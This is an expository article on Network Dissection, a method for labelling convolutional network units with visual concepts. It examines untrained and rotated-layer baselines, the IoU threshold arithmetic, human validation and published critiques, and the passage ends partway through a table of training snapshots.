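# Network Dissection scores in untrained and rotated convolutional networks

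## Units, directions and the two comparisons

Network Dissection is a method for labelling the units of an image-recognition network with visual concepts, such as a colour, a texture or an object like a lamp. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for convolutional neural networks, then the usual architecture in computer vision. For each unit in a layer, the method finds the concept that best matches the places in an image where the unit is active. The layer's score is the number of different concepts that its units cover.

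A layer's score means little by itself. If a layer of 256 units covers 60 concepts, that might be a lot, or it might be what any 256 image filters would get from a list of more than a thousand concepts. Researchers have used two comparisons to find out. One runs the method on an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. The other replaces the trained layer's units with random mixtures of those units.

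### Layers, units and ReLU

A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer has a set of filters, small grids of weights that slide across the previous layer's output. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the values under it. These sums make up an activation map, which shows roughly where the filter's pattern appears in the image. A layer's output is a stack of these maps. *Chapter 12 Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of one map for horizontal edges and another for vertical ones. A unit is one filter with its map. Many authors call a unit a "neuron" or "channel". AlexNet, an early image classifier that appears throughout this literature, has five convolutional layers, and the last of them, conv5, has 256 units.

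Each unit applies an activation function to its weighted sum before passing the result to the next layer. Tomasi's *Deep Convolutional Neural Nets* defines a neuron as computing a weighted sum a of the inputs and a constant, then outputting h(a) for some nonlinear function h. The usual choice in these networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, where h(a) = max(0, a), which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so the output of unit 7 depends on its own weighted sum and not on unit 8's.

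### A 45-degree turn

In a layer with only two units, one might respond to fur and the other to wheels. Suppose that at some position in an image the fur unit has the value 3 and the wheel unit the value 1. These values are the coordinates of a point on a graph with the fur unit along one axis and the wheel unit along the other. *Feature Visualization* (2017) calls the set of all such points activation space. A single unit is an axis of this space, and a combination of units is some other vector in it.

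A direction in activation space defines a weighted sum of the units' activations. With weights (1, 0), the sum is the fur unit's activation alone. With weights (0.71, 0.71), the sum mixes the fur and wheel units equally, and at the point (3, 1) it is about 2.83. A single unit is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero.

Rotating both axes by 45 degrees gives the same points new coordinates. The first is the sum of the wheel and fur values, divided by √2, and the second is the wheel value minus the fur value, also divided by √2.

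| What is at this position | Fur unit | Wheel unit | First rotated unit | Second rotated unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little fur | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| A little wheel | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Much fur, a little wheel | 3 | 1 | 2.83 | −1.41 |

Rotating the axes loses no information, since rotating them back recovers the original pair exactly. But the first rotated unit has the same value for a little fur as for a little wheel, so it would be hard to give it a one-word label. All the concepts are still in the layer, but each no longer has its own axis.

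In a real layer the arithmetic is the same, with more axes. A rotation multiplies the list of 256 activations at each position by an orthogonal matrix Q, and the transpose of Q undoes it. Bau and colleagues point out that a network that rotates its activations and then applies the transpose before the next layer computes exactly what the original network computed. A random direction among 256 units mixes many more units than the fur and wheels example. If its squared weights sum to 1, a typical weight is about 1/16 in size, positive or negative, so the direction contains a small amount of nearly every unit.

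### Szegedy and colleagues' inspection of random directions

Before 2013, researchers who wanted to know what a hidden unit had learned usually collected the images that activated it most strongly and looked for what they had in common. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) noticed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that studying units one by one relied on an untested assumption that the units are a better set of axes than some other set.

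φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations on image x. They inspected unit i by searching a set of images that the network had not trained on for those with the largest value in place i of the list. They inspected a random direction by drawing a random vector v and searching the same set for the images with the largest weighted sum of φ(x), with v as the weights. They did this first with a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and searched the MNIST test images. (It is unclear exactly what this network was, because their list of MNIST architectures mentions only a fully connected network and a classifier on top of an autoencoder.) Then they repeated it with AlexNet and the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The paper also covers a third network, QuocNet, which learned from about ten million YouTube images, but this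 comparison does not include it.

The rows of images seemed similarly meaningful whether they came from a unit or a random direction. One MNIST unit picked out digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and another picked out digits with a diagonal straight stroke. One random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left, and another picked out digits with a round stroke at the top. The rows for AlexNet also seemed meaningful in both conditions. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the units are no better than a random basis for inspecting a layer, and that the semantic information belongs to the space as a whole. They compared this to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words, in which directions carry meaning but single coordinates probably do not.

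The only evidence was visual inspection. Szegedy and colleagues published a few example rows for each condition and described what the images shared. They did not define a score, use independent raters, or report how many units and how many directions passed. Coherence is also easy to find in MNIST, because it contains only ten kinds of image, and a row of almost all 2s will share a stroke somewhere. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that the top images explain a layer's behaviour on only a particular subset of inputs.

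*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the extended version of the Network Dissection paper, compared the best single-unit detectors of five concepts with the best detectors of the same concepts after a random rotation. For some concepts, including heads, the top images for the rotated direction looked highly consistent, but over the whole dataset that direction matched the concept less well than the single unit did. A direction can therefore have excellent top images and still be a mediocre detector, so inspecting top images will tend to make random directions look as good as units even when they are worse.

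*Feature Visualization* offers a reconciliation based on its authors' experience, which is that random directions often seem interpretable, but at a lower rate than units. This is probably about right, and it is consistent with the 2013 figures, since a handful of good rows can't show how often random directions are interpretable. However, it is an informal judgement, and the authors hand-picked the random directions shown in the article for interpretability.

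### The two hypotheses

Bau and colleagues made the disagreement measurable. They set out two explanations of why people keep finding interpretable units.

Hypothesis 1 is that interpretable concepts lie in most directions of activation space. Single units would then be interpretable because most directions are, and labeling a unit would be no more justified than labeling any mixture of units. Bau and colleagues called this the "default assumption" and cited Szegedy's group for it. Hypothesis 2 is that alignment between a concept and a direction is unusual, and that interpretable units exist because learning converges to a special basis in which single units represent the meaningful factors.

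The extended paper words Hypothesis 1 more precisely. In the original, interpreting single units "may not be" a meaningful way to understand a layer. Zhou and colleagues say that under this hypothesis the interpretations of units would be no more meaningful than those of any other direction. An experiment can settle this comparison.

Hypothesis 1 holds that concepts lie in most directions, so a rotated layer should cover about as many concepts as before, though not the same ones. If learning has instead placed concepts on the unit axes, as Hypothesis 2 holds, the count should drop. The count fell by 80 percent in AlexNet's conv5, which Bau and colleagues took as evidence against Hypothesis 1 and as consistent with Hypothesis 2.

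"Consistent with" is the right way to describe how a drop under rotation bears on Hypothesis 2. The hypothesis is that concepts line up with units unusually often and that learning is the reason. The drop supports the alignment but does not identify its cause, because the trained layer and its rotated copy have had the same training and differ only in the choice of axes.

### What makes a basis privileged

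A basis here is a complete set of axes for activation space. In the unit basis, each axis corresponds to one unit. Whether there is any reason to expect concepts to align with these axes depends on the operations the network applies to the activations.

In some networks, nothing distinguishes the directions of individual neurons from other directions in the same layer. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) gives the simplest case, a two-layer network with no activation function, which computes W₂W₁x. Rotating the first layer's output by any orthogonal matrix O and applying the inverse in the second layer gives W₂O⁻¹OW₁x, which is the same function. Every rotation of the hidden layer is therefore an equally good solution, and an individual neuron could correspond to any direction in that layer.

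ReLU spoils this freedom, and the fur and wheel units show how. Applied to (3, 1), ReLU changes nothing, since both values are positive. Rotate the pair first and it becomes (2.83, −1.41). ReLU now erases the negative value and leaves (2.83, 0), and turning the axes back gives (2, 2). A position with three times as much fur as wheel has become one with equal amounts of each, and no later layer can repair the damage, because a position that really was (2, 2) would have produced the same output. (The rotation in Bau and colleagues' comparison does no such harm. There the network can undo Q before anything else happens to the numbers.)

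The term "privileged basis" comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). A basis is privileged when something about the architecture, such as an activation function, makes its directions special and so may encourage features to line up with them. The paper uses "feature" to mean, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents. It lists the neurons of convolutional networks as an example of a privileged basis and word embeddings as an example of a representation without one.

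The definition is weaker than the word "privileged" suggests. It describes only an incentive for features to align with neurons, and Elhage and colleagues say explicitly that features often don't. They describe an opposing force, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so it cannot give each feature its own neuron. On their account, a privileged basis is the minimum condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable, but it does not guarantee that the neuron is.

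A basis can also be privileged because of how a network learned, not only because of how it is built. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) lists initialisers, regularisers and optimisers alongside activation functions among the things that can single out directions. The best-known case comes from language models. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found extreme values concentrated in particular coordinates of a part of the network where the architecture gives almost no reason to prefer one coordinate over another. They provisionally attributed this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate.

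### Three claims, and what each comparison can test

The claim that single units are special may mean that units match concepts more often than random directions do. It could also mean, much more ambitiously, that units match concepts better than every other basis, including one found by deliberate search. Or it may be a causal claim that training makes units special and the architecture alone does not.

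Rotation is a good test of whether units score higher than random directions. The rotated layer has the same number of axes, the same information and the same training, so any difference in the count must come from the choice of axes. More recently, Robinson (2025) used a random rotation as the chance level when measuring how far a small subset of a network's neurons accounts for its similarity to brain activity.

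Random rotations give almost no evidence about whether units beat every other basis. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, note that a layer's activation space has infinitely many bases, and random draws cover them very poorly. In a space of 256 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any fixed target has a standard deviation of 1/16, so a direction within even 45 degrees of the target would be more than eleven standard deviations from the mean. If a layer had another basis in which concepts separated more cleanly than in its units, no practical number of random rotations would reveal it.

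There are reasons to think such a basis might exist. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) treats the unit basis as one choice among many. It objects that this basis ignores how networks distribute representations across neurons, and that one neuron can stand for several concepts. To test the strong claim, researchers have to fit directions to data or to concept labels and compare those directions with the units.

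The comparison with an untrained network tests the claim about training. Bau and colleagues included an AlexNet with random weights among the networks they tested. It has the same filter sizes, the same 256 units in conv5 and the same ReLU as the trained network, so its unit basis is privileged in the architectural sense. Its count is what architecture, ordinary regularities in images and a lenient matching rule can produce together without training, so if the trained network scores far higher, training has contributed something.

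A random network may score lower than a trained one because its units are poorly aligned with concepts, or because it represents few recognisable concepts in any direction. Counting the concepts its units detect can't distinguish these explanations, so the untrained layer has to be rotated as well. If rotation removes most of the trained layer's concepts but none of the untrained layer's, the advantage of single units over other directions appeared during training. If the untrained layer also loses a good share of its concepts, some of that advantage existed before training, and ReLU is the likely cause.

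Even a clean result would not quite establish that alignment comes from training rather than architecture. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes a mechanism that needs both, in which the activation function makes certain directions stand out and training may then rearrange the network's representations in response. On that account, a network with random weights would show little alignment because this rearrangement has not happened, and a trained network without a unit-by-unit activation function would show little because those directions would stand out less.

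## How the score is computed and what a unit needs to pass

Network Dissection treats a unit as a crude segmentation program, which marks the pixels of an image that show a particular thing. The unit marks the pixels where it is most active. The score measures how much these pixels overlap with the ones that human annotators have marked as showing, say, a lamp. The network needs no further training, since Bau and colleagues only run each image through it once and record the activations.

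### Broden

The labelled images come from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. Bau and colleagues built it from five existing collections and added colour names, which a program assigned to every pixel. Each colour appears in 59,250 images on average, so Broden has roughly 60,000 images.

| Category | Concepts | Images per concept (average) | Origin of the labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
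| Scene | 468 | 38 | ADE |
| Object | 584 | 491 | ADE, Pascal-Context |
| Part | 234 | 854 | ADE, Pascal-Part |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | OpenSurfaces |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Computed from the pixels |

The rows add up to 1,376 concepts, but the two Network Dissection papers give the total as 1,197, and neither explains the difference. It may arise because some words occur in more than one category but count only once in the total.

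Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image, while object, part and material labels apply to outlined regions. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg" counts in Broden as "cat", as "leg" and, if the cat is black, as "black". Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored positions such as "left" and "top", excluded 29 overly general words such as "machine" for "car", and kept only concepts with at least 10 images.

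### From activation map to label

Bau and colleagues first set a threshold T for each unit. They collect the unit's activations at every position of every Broden image and choose the value that only 0.5 percent of them exceed. Because T is set separately for each unit, a unit gains nothing from having large activations everywhere. In VGG-16, another image classifier they tested, the maps of the last convolutional layers have 14 × 14 = 196 positions, so 0.5 percent is about one position per image on average. If a unit's activations exceed T in only one image out of 20, they do so at about 20 positions in each of those images.

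The activation map is much coarser than the image, so the second step enlarges it. Bilinear interpolation fills the gaps between neighbouring positions with averages of their values, weighted by distance. With a 14 × 14 map and a 224 × 224 pixel image, each position stands for a block of 16 × 16 pixels, so a region drawn from the map can't follow the outline of a chair leg. Zhou and colleagues add that the enlarged map may be misaligned by a few pixels.

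The third step turns the enlarged map into a mask containing every pixel whose value is at least T. From then on, every pixel in the mask counts equally, however strong its activation.

The mask M and a concept's labelled region L then give the intersection over union:

IoU = (sum over images of the pixels in both M and L) / (sum over images of the pixels in M or L or both)

Both sums run over all the images before the division, so the IoU is a single figure for the data set, not an average of per-image scores. Suppose the images contain 100,000 pixels, of which the mask covers 500 and the concept 2,000. If 100 pixels belong to both, the union has 500 + 2,000 − 100 = 2,400 pixels and the IoU is 100/2,400, or about 0.042. Mask pixels on images without the concept enlarge the union and lower the score, as do concept pixels that the mask misses.

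For a texture, the sums include only images that have at least one texture label, and the same rule applies to the other categories. A street photograph from ADE may well show a striped awning that nobody has labelled "striped". Without this rule, a response to the awning would count as a mistake and lower the unit's score.

Bau and colleagues compute the IoU of every unit with every concept. A unit passes, and counts as a detector, if its IoU with at least one concept exceeds 0.04. If it passes for several concepts, its label is the one with the highest IoU. The layer's score is its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different labels among its detectors. If three units have the label "dog" and one has "grass", the layer has four detectors and two unique detectors. A concept that is never a unit's label adds nothing to the score, even if dozens of units pass for it.

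### Chance level and passing conditions

How hard it is for a unit to reach an IoU of 0.04, out of a maximum of 1, depends on how much of the images the concept covers. This follows from the formula, though the papers don't report the share of pixels that each concept covers.

Let t be the share of pixels in the mask, here 0.005, and p the share of pixels that show the concept. If the mask has nothing to do with the concept, the two overlap on a share pt of the pixels. The union is p + t − pt, so

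IoU by chance = pt / (p + t − pt)

The chance level rises with p but stays below t, because no concept covers every pixel. It is therefore below 0.005 for every concept, and the cutoff of 0.04 is more than eight times as high.

To pass, a unit needs an overlap I with I / (p + t − I) > 0.04. Solving for I gives

I > 0.04(p + t) / 1.04

Dividing by t gives the share of the mask that has to lie on the concept.

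| Share of pixels showing the concept | IoU by chance | Share of the mask that must lie on the concept | Multiple of the chance share | Highest possible IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.0008 | 5% | 46 | 0.20 |
| 0.5% | 0.0025 | 8% | 15 | 1.00 |
| 2% | 0.0040 | 19% | 10 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.0048 | 81% | 8 | 0.05 |
| 12.5% | 0.0048 | 100% | 8 | 0.04 |

A unit can thus be a detector for a concept that covers 2 percent of the pixels even if about 80 percent of its mask lies outside the concept. For a concept that covers 10 percent, most of the mask has to lie on it. At 12.5 percent, even a mask that lies entirely on the concept scores exactly 0.04, so no unit can pass for a concept of that size or larger. If a concept covers less than 0.02 percent of the pixels, a unit could mark every pixel of it and still fail, because the rest of its mask makes the union too large.

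The last column of the table is the smaller of p and t divided by the larger. It reaches 1 only when the concept and the mask cover equal areas of the images. Bau and colleagues describe the IoU as comparable across networks, which is reasonable because every network is scored on the same concepts, but it isn't comparable across concepts. A score of 0.05 is the best possible result for a concept that covers 10 percent of the pixels and a marginal one for a concept that covers 0.5 percent. The rule that a unit keeps its highest-scoring label therefore favours concepts of about the same size as the mask.

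This puts colours at a disadvantage. Every pixel has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers 9 percent of the pixels, and a unit needs 74 percent of its mask on such a colour to pass. No unit can pass on a colour that covers an eighth of the pixels or more. Zhou and colleagues found a matching pattern when they varied the mask from 0.25 to 4 percent of positions in the conv5 layer of an AlexNet trained on photographs of places. With larger masks, more units received generic labels such as colours and textures. One unit that picked out paintings and another that picked out horses both became "brown" detectors. Zhou and colleagues take this as a reason for the tight threshold, which brings out what a unit specifically responds to. That seems fair, but part of the shift is arithmetic, because a mask of 4 percent raises the limit on the size of a concept from 12.5 percent of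 the pixels to 100 percent.

### When the mask does not cover 0.5 percent

The figures in the table assume that the mask covers 0.5 percent of the pixels included in the sums. Bau and colleagues set the threshold on the whole of Broden but score each concept only on images with labels in its category, so the mask can cover a different share of those pixels. For colours, the share stays close to 0.5 percent because every image has colour labels.

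The effect can be large for textures. The 47 textures have an average of 140 images each, or about 6,600 images in total if each has one texture label, which is roughly a tenth of the collection. In the extreme case, a unit exceeds its threshold only on these images. Its mask then covers 0.5 percent of all pixels but about 4.6 percent of the pixels in the texture images. The average texture covers one forty-seventh of those pixels, or about 2.1 percent. The unit passes for that texture if 5.6 percent of its mask lies on the texture, which is less than three times the share expected by chance. Under the standard assumption, it would need 20 percent, or more than nine times the chance share. A filter that responds to close-up photographs of surfaces in general, with a slight preference for one kind, could therefore qualify as a texture detector.

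The error can also go the other way. Suppose a unit responds mainly to street scenes, and its mask covers only 0.05 percent of the texture images. Then no concept that covers 1.25 percent or more of those images can pass, however well the mask fits it, and this rules out the average texture.

Enlarging the map also slightly changes the share of it above the threshold, because the threshold is computed from the coarse positions but applied to the interpolated pixels. If fewer than 0.5 percent of a unit's activations are positive, no positive threshold can be exceeded by 0.5 percent of them.

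None of these effects changes the bound on chance much. The IoU by chance is always smaller than both the share of the evaluated images that the mask covers and the share that the concept covers. A mask and a concept of equal size would each have to cover nearly 8 percent of the pixels to reach an IoU of 0.04 by chance.

### The best of 1,197 concepts

Each unit is tested against 1,197 concepts, so it has 1,197 chances to pass. If an arbitrary filter had one chance in a thousand of passing for any given concept, and the concepts were independent, it would pass for at least one of them about 70 percent of the time. Concepts in Broden overlap a good deal (for example, cats have legs), so the effective number of chances is smaller, but the maximum of many scores will still be higher than a typical score.

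This can do harm because real masks come in patches and a rare concept may have only 10 images, so a few patches that overlap it by chance can raise its score. If masks were scattered, unrelated pixels, their IoU with almost any concept would be very close to the chance value, far below 0.04, because Broden contains hundreds of millions of pixels.

A more serious difficulty is that every filter's response depends on the content of the photographs. Suppose swimming pools cover 0.1 percent of the pixels. A filter that responds only to saturated blue would pass as a pool detector if 5 percent of its mask fell on pools and covered about a quarter of all pool pixels. The list of concepts is so long that it often includes one with a colour or texture that a simple filter happens to pick up.

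The independent mask is therefore too weak a baseline. It shows that a score of 0.04 is beyond random noise, but not how many concepts a layer of arbitrary image filters would cover. That number depends on how colours, edges and textures occur with objects in photographs, so it can't be calculated from the formula and has to be measured on actual filters. This is why the method is run on an untrained network and a rotated layer.

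Choosing the highest of many scores also inflates the chosen score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, recommend finding a unit's label on one set of images and testing it on another. Network Dissection uses the same images for both.

### What human raters made of the labels

Bau and colleagues checked the labels with paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The units came from an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of photographs in 205 scene categories. For each unit, raters saw 15 images with the unit's most active patches highlighted and answered yes or no to whether a given word or phrase described most of the patches.

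Zhou and colleagues compared Network Dissection's labels with phrases written by people. The phrases came from an earlier study, in which three raters looked at each unit's top patches and described what they saw. Other raters then judged whether the description was valid, and only units that passed counted as interpretable. In the main check, Zhou and colleagues mixed the phrases and labels at random and did not reveal the source of each.

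| Layer | Interpretable units | Human descriptions accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The 71 percent for conv5 is usually cited in support of the method, but it covers only the 194 units that people had already found interpretable. If raters had rejected the labels of all the other 62 units, the figure for the whole layer would be about 54 percent. Within conv5, raters accepted 75 percent of the labels for objects and for parts and 86 percent for scenes, but only 39 percent for textures. They accepted 96 percent of the human descriptions of the same texture units, so these units did have a recognisable pattern and the automatic label often missed it.

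Bau and colleagues attribute the low figure at conv1 to Broden's vocabulary, whose colours and textures suit only a minority of the units there. Late-layer counts made up mostly of objects are therefore more trustworthy than texture counts or early-layer counts.

The check uses the images that activate the unit most, as Szegedy and colleagues' inspection did, so raters can't see images that contain the concept but don't activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that is active only for the three pets. The label "animal" fits all three active images, so it does as well as "pet" on the raters' test. But "animal" has an IoU of only 0.5, compared with 1 for "pet", because half of the animals don't activate the unit.

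Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 ways of scoring a label. One test removed half of a correct concept's labels at random, and a second made the concept too broad. A sound score should drop in both cases. Only five measures passed, including IoU. They stress that passing is necessary but not sufficient for a measure to be reliable. IoU's result does suggest that the automatic score is in one respect stricter than the human check meant to validate it.

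Places205-AlexNet is also a trained network, and the check included no units from an untrained or rotated layer. It is therefore unknown how often raters would accept a label for an arbitrary direction that scored above 0.04.

### The 2020 version

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) revised the method in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. Most importantly, they replaced Broden's human annotations with labels from a segmentation network trained on ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes. This let them use any images they liked. For the classifier in their study, they chose images it had not trained on from Places365, a collection with 365 scene categories.

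The new list has 1,825 concepts. More than a thousand of these are halves of objects, because the revision adds the top, bottom, left and right halves of each of 335 object classes as separate parts. The list also includes materials and colours, but no textures or scenes.

Automatic labels contain errors. The segmentation network's own mean IoU is 23.4 percent for objects, 28.8 percent for parts and 54.2 percent for materials, so a unit that matched an object perfectly could still score lower because of errors in the labels. However, every image now has labels of every kind, so the IoU is computed over all images, the same ones used to set the threshold.

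Bau and colleagues also doubled the mask in 2020, from the top 0.5 percent to the top 1 percent, and kept the cut at 4 percent. This makes it easier for a unit to pass for large concepts. If a concept covers 10 percent of the pixels, 42 percent of the mask now has to lie on it instead of 81 percent. If it covers 0.1 percent, the requirement drops only from 4.6 to 4.2 percent. A unit can now pass only for concepts that cover less than 25 percent of the pixels. Counts from the two versions are not comparable, since the concepts, the images and the mask all differ. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which has 512 units, the new version found 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

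### Bus detectors that miss buses

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested whether units labelled as object detectors actually detect those objects. They took all 49 units that Zhou and colleagues had labelled as bus detectors in one layer of each of three networks. They presented 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each class, including 300 photographs from three classes of bus. For each unit, they counted how many of the 100 photographs that activated it most were of buses.

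| Network and training images | Bus detectors | Range of IoU | Buses among the top 100 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16, Places365 | 7 | 0.04 to 0.15 | 8 to 53 |
| GoogLeNet, Places365 | 17 | 0.04 to 0.17 | 0 to 41 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 25 | 0.04 to 0.11 | 0 to 58 |

No unit reached 60. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest IoU had no bus among its top 100 images, and seven other units also had none. (Two of these eight have identical values in every column, which may be a copying error.) All 49 units were, on average, more active for buses than for other things, but most were also active to some degree for the majority of the other photographs. Gale and colleagues concluded that the units have some sensitivity to buses but poor specificity, and that calling them object detectors is a mistake.

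In the method's defense, a random sample of 100 photographs would contain 0.3 buses on average, so the weakest VGG-16 unit, with 8, does about 27 times better than chance, and the best of the 49 does more than 190 times better. Network Dissection also measures where in an image a unit is active, whereas Gale and colleagues checked which category each photograph belonged to, and a photograph from another category may have a bus in the background.

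The base rate doesn't explain why the units with no bus in their top 100 were labelled "bus". They may respond to something like a row of windows, which often belongs to a bus in Broden's scenes but more often to something else in ImageNet. If so, the label describes the units' behaviour on Broden but not on other images.

Gale and colleagues also report false-alarm rates above 99 percent for units in AlexNet's fully connected layers, which have no activation maps and which Network Dissection doesn't score. These units respond to monarch butterflies, but more than 99 percent of the photographs above the best threshold for detecting butterflies showed something else. The low base rate is again part of the reason, since only 1,241 of about 720,000 photographs showed a monarch butterfly.

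In the 2020 study by Bau and colleagues, a VGG-16 unit labelled "airplane" had an IoU of only 9.0 percent, yet a simple threshold on its peak activation separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from all the others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the rate of correct rejections, so it gives airplanes and everything else equal weight, however rare airplanes are.

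The two kinds of result are compatible because the same unit can do well on one measure and very badly on the other. Suppose the unit exceeds its threshold on 85.6 percent of airplane photographs and 14.4 percent of other photographs. In a collection where 2 of 1,000 equally large classes are airplanes, about 99 percent of the photographs above the threshold would show something else.

Gale and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as an object detector is a matter of terminology. The term matters little for the comparison with untrained and rotated layers, because two layers can still differ in how many units overlap with a concept far more than chance, even if none of these units could find buses reliably. But that count shouldn't be taken as the number of working detectors.

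### Low scores and unexplained cut

The philosopher Freiesleben (2023) argues in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that a part of a network represents a concept only if it is active for instances of the concept and if removing it takes away what the concept contributes to the network's predictions. He finds the evidence for both conditions weak. The best example units have an IoU of about 30 percent, and the papers don't explain the IoU threshold of 0.04. Even in ResNet, the network with the highest counts, only a small fraction of units pass. Only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, and up to 37 units share the label "airplane".

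His figure of 30 percent is right. On the project page of Bau and colleagues, ten example units from a late ResNet layer have IoUs between 0.087 and 0.293. But he takes this to mean that the unit and the concept match only to 30 percent, which ignores how mask size limits the IoU. If a concept covers 1 percent of the pixels, a mask of 0.5 percent can cover at most half of it, so the IoU cannot exceed 0.5 however selective the unit is. A unit that scores 0.293 for this concept has 68 percent of its mask on the concept. For comparison, the segmentation network of 2020, which was trained on labelled objects, has a mean IoU of 23.4 percent for objects.

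Freiesleben's complaint is justified for units near the threshold. At an IoU of 0.04, most of the mask usually lies on other things, yet the unit adds as much to the count as one that scores 0.29. The threshold is supported by being well above the chance level, but 0.03 or 0.06 would also be well above it. Freiesleben also has a point about duplicates, although the number of unique detectors corrects for them by counting the 37 airplane units once.

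The 2020 paper has better evidence than the original on the role units play in the network's predictions. Bau and colleagues removed units from VGG-16 by forcing their output to zero, then measured how well the network could tell one scene class from all the others. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. For ski resorts, accuracy fell from 81.4 to 64.0 percent when they removed the four most important units, which were labeled snow, mountain, house and tree, and to 53.5 percent when they removed the 20 most important. When they kept only those 20 of the 512 units, accuracy was still 77.7 percent. Across all 365 classes, removing each class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy to an average of 53.0 percent.

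This falls somewhat short of what Freiesleben demands, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by their effect on accuracy and looked at the labels afterwards. They did find that units important to many classes tend to have a higher IoU. They ran a closer test on a network that generates pictures of churches, removing the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees. This cut the number of tree pixels by 53.3 percent and left the buildings in place, which is direct evidence that the label describes something the units do, although in a generator rather than a classifier.

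### Concepts missing from the list

A unit can score only for concepts that someone has labelled. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to the corner of a room, which most people recognise but Broden has no label for. A unit for the legs of wooden stools might also fail, because it would overlap so little with "chair". Some units respond to broader groups than any label covers. One GoogLeNet unit responds to horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets. The method also cannot detect a concept that several units represent jointly, because it scores units one at a time.

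A gap in the vocabulary lowers the count of every layer. It distorts a comparison only if it lowers one count more than the other, which is a real possibility with untrained networks. A random filter may respond consistently to some arrangement of light and dark that has no name. Its failure to pass would then show only that it matches no concept in Broden, not that it responds to nothing in particular. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the number of unique detectors may favour large networks, but this doesn't affect the comparisons here because a layer and its rotated or untrained counterpart have the same number of units.

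### Other cuts

Bau and colleagues state that their qualitative results don't depend on the IoU threshold of 0.04. They say a different threshold changes the number of units that count as detectors in every network but doesn't change the order of the networks. Neither paper shows data for this. Zhou and colleagues' experiment with masks of different sizes changes which pixels belong to the mask but keeps the IoU threshold fixed, so it doesn't test this claim.

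The claim is plausible, but it concerns the order of the networks, whereas the comparisons with untrained and rotated layers depend on the size of a difference. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 would make the drop look smaller if many units of a rotated layer score between 0.03 and 0.04, but would hardly matter if they score around 0.01. The full distribution of each layer's best IoU scores would show which is the case.

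## Concept detectors in untrained and trained networks

Bau and colleagues' project page lists a random-weight AlexNet among the baseline models, next to AlexNets trained on ImageNet, on Places205, on Places365 and on a mixture of ImageNet and Places. Its score would show how many concepts 256 arbitrary filters cover, but neither Network Dissection paper states that number in its text, breaks it down by category or discusses the result. Other networks give indirect evidence of how much of a trained layer's score would be there without training.

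The best substitute comes from the same project, in which Bau and colleagues also dissected a network at many points during its training, starting when it had hardly begun to learn.

### After nine iterations

The network is an AlexNet being trained to classify the photographs in Places205. Bau and colleagues list 20 snapshots of it, the first after a single training iteration and the last after 2,400,818. Each iteration adjusts the weights once, using a batch of 256 images. Places205 has 2.4 million images, so one pass through it takes a little over 9,000 iterations.

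For each snapshot, MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where the project was based, published lists of the units in a layer with their labels and IoUs, and titled each list with its result. The list for the third convolutional layer, conv3, after nine iterations is titled *55/384 units covering 10 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*. By then the network had processed 2,304 images, about a thousandth of the collection. Nine updates probably left the weights close to their random starting values, although neither paper reports how far they had moved.

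About one unit in seven already passed as a concept detector. Four units had the label "sky", and one each had "grass", "road" and "floor". At least eleven had the texture label "chequered". The two best sky units each had an IoU of 0.09, more than twice the threshold.

In the later lists for conv3, 76 of 384 units cover 30 concepts at iteration 27,396, and 101 units cover 38 concepts at iteration 300,818, about where this network's normal training ended. In the conv4 list, from iteration 1,108, 166 of 384 units cover 20 concepts. In the three conv5 lists, 88 of 256 units cover 29 concepts at iteration 12,164, 102 units cover 64 concepts at iteration 1,200,818, and 99 units cover 61 concepts in the last snapshot.

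| Layer | Iteration | Passes through Places205 | Detectors | Share of units | Unique detectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conv3 | 9 | 0.001 | 55 | 14% | 10 |
| conv3 | 27,396 | 2.9 | 76 | 20% | 30 |
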